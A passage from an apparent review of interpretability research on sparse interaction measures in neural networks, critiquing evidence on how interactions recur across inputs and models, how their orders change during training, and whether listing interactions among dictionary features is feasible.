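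This kind of recurrence requires players that represent the same thing in every input. An annotator can mark the left eye in every photograph, but the seventh patch of a grid may show an eye in one picture and hair in another. The result is therefore partly due to the annotations. Li and Zhang also divided faces automatically into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. The interactions were again sparse, and some, such as one between the two eyes, recurred in several pictures. Li and Zhang give examples of this recurrence but don't report how often it occurs.

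A second test compares networks trained for the same task. For two VGG-13 image classifiers, 61% of the interactions above the 5% threshold in one were also salient in the other. The share was 95% for interactions more than 30% as strong as the strongest. Random selections of the same number of interactions usually overlapped by less than 5%.

The random baseline draws from sets of every size, which makes it too easy to beat. Nine players form 45 sets of one or two. If each network's list were 30 sets picked at random from those 45, two lists would share two thirds of their members on average. A baseline of random sets with the same mix of sizes would show whether the networks agree on which parts interact, or only that both lists contain mostly small sets.

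Li and Zhang's experiments with corrupted data give better evidence that recurrence reflects learning. They trained networks on signal-strength data for locating a device indoors and gave some training examples random labels. As the proportion of random labels grew, fewer interactions recurred across inputs, and an interaction was less likely to favour the same class from one input to the next. Adding noise to the inputs had the same effect. The players and the method stayed the same, so the decline must come from what the networks learned.

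The 2026 comparison of language models is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. Individual effects and pairwise interactions overlapped most between the models. However, the study used only tokens to which both models in a pair gave the highest probability, which selects cases where the models already agree. It also extracted the interactions with the method of Chen and colleagues, which favours terms that several models share.

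### Orders during training

Ren and colleagues (2024) tracked interactions through training in image classifiers, a language model and a network for three-dimensional objects. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions weakened and low-order ones strengthened. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of increasing order. This phase began around when the gap between test loss and training loss started to widen, a sign of overfitting.

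The untrained networks are a useful control because the players, the masking rule and the readout were the same before and after training. The low orders in a trained network therefore aren't simply a product of the method. The comparison also depends less on the choice of players than a single measurement does, because the players stay fixed while the network changes.

Medium orders probably stand out before training because Ren and colleagues add up the strength of all interactions of each order, and ten players form more sets of five than of any other size. For independent random scores, the total strength would peak at order 6. The threshold is a share of the full effect. That effect is likely to be small in an untrained network, so weak and irregular variations can pass the threshold. Ren and colleagues also describe the first phase as the removal of noise. The published curves show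 how strength is divided among the orders, not whether an untrained network has more salient interactions than a trained one.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a VGG-16 classifier on 200 images. They also trained a second copy of the network on separate data and checked which interactions the two networks shared. More than 70% of the interaction strength at order 1 was shared, compared with about a third at order 6. They conclude that high-order interactions generalise less well. Part of the difference could be noise, whose variance doubles with each added player.

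### From a short list to a short computation

A short list of interactions doesn't show that the network performs a short computation. The theorem and the counts use only the scores of masked inputs, so a lookup table of the 1,024 scores for one text would have exactly the same interactions as the network. Ren and colleagues emphasise that their proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture, which also means that an analyst can't use it to learn what happens inside any particular architecture.

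Zhang and colleagues partly accept this. They describe the interactions as properties of the whole network, separate from its neurons and circuits, and acknowledge that other descriptions of the same behaviour are possible. But they also suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because they transfer between models. Two programs that compute the same function by different steps would share all their interactions, so one would expect a description of behaviour to transfer.

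An example from Li and Zhang shows that a list of interactions can differ from the most natural description. The language model OPT-1.3B completed a sentence about diabetes and how the body "uses and stores" something. The effect on the next word was 3.10 for "Diabetes", 3.08 for the pair "body" and "stores", and −2.01 for all three words together. These are listed as three separate patterns, but they could also be two partly redundant clues, with the negative term correcting for evidence counted twice.

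Sparsity on each input also doesn't limit the number of interactions across all inputs. A network could use 50 interactions on each of a million texts, with different ones each time. Ren and colleagues argue that this is a contradiction because it would require an explosively large number of patterns, but their theorem covers one input at a time and so allows a large total. Interactions also recurred less often in Li and Zhang's networks with random labels. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether interactions recur, and the best evidence so far comes from single classes of objects with annotated parts.

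### Listing the interactions among learned features

The difference between a count and a density matters when the players are dictionary features. A dictionary of a million features has $10^6(10^6-1)/2$, or about $5 \times 10^{11}$, pairs. Testing each pair once at 1,000 evaluations per second would take about 16 years for a single input. If one pair in a thousand interacted, the list would have 500 million entries. Listing all interactions is therefore practical only if they are extremely sparse in that particular dictionary. The experiments with ten players can't establish this, because their counts are compatible with nearly every pair interacting.

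SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, shows that researchers can search for interactions among many more players. With 1,000 words or sentences there are 499,500 pairs, and SPEX avoids testing each one by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients matter. Because SPEX is designed to return a short list, getting one doesn't confirm that assumption. Accurate predictions for masked inputs not used in the fit are better evidence. Even then, an AND of many players can go undetected, because it affects very few of the randomly masked inputs.

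Most features are inactive on any one input, which leaves fewer pairs to test. In the largest GPT-2 dictionary discussed earlier, about 44 features fired at a time, forming roughly 940 pairs, few enough to test them all. Combining the lists of pairs from many inputs is harder, because different features fire on each one. The small additivity residuals that Ma and colleagues measured suggest that many pairs could be left out with little loss when predicting the effect of removing features at random. The residuals don't identify the rare pairs that matter a lot on a particular input.

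The number of interacting partners per feature would be a more useful measure than the density. If each of a million features interacted with 20 others, the full list would have 10 million pairs, which a computer can store and search. If the number of partners doubled whenever the dictionary doubled, the list would grow with the square of the dictionary size. Researchers could estimate the number of partners, and how it changes with dictionary size, by testing a sample of features against every feature that fires with them. They could do this in dictionaries of several sizes, with the same layer and threshold for each. Sampling random pairs from the whole dictionary would work poorly, because with 20 partners per feature only about one pair in 50,000 would interact.
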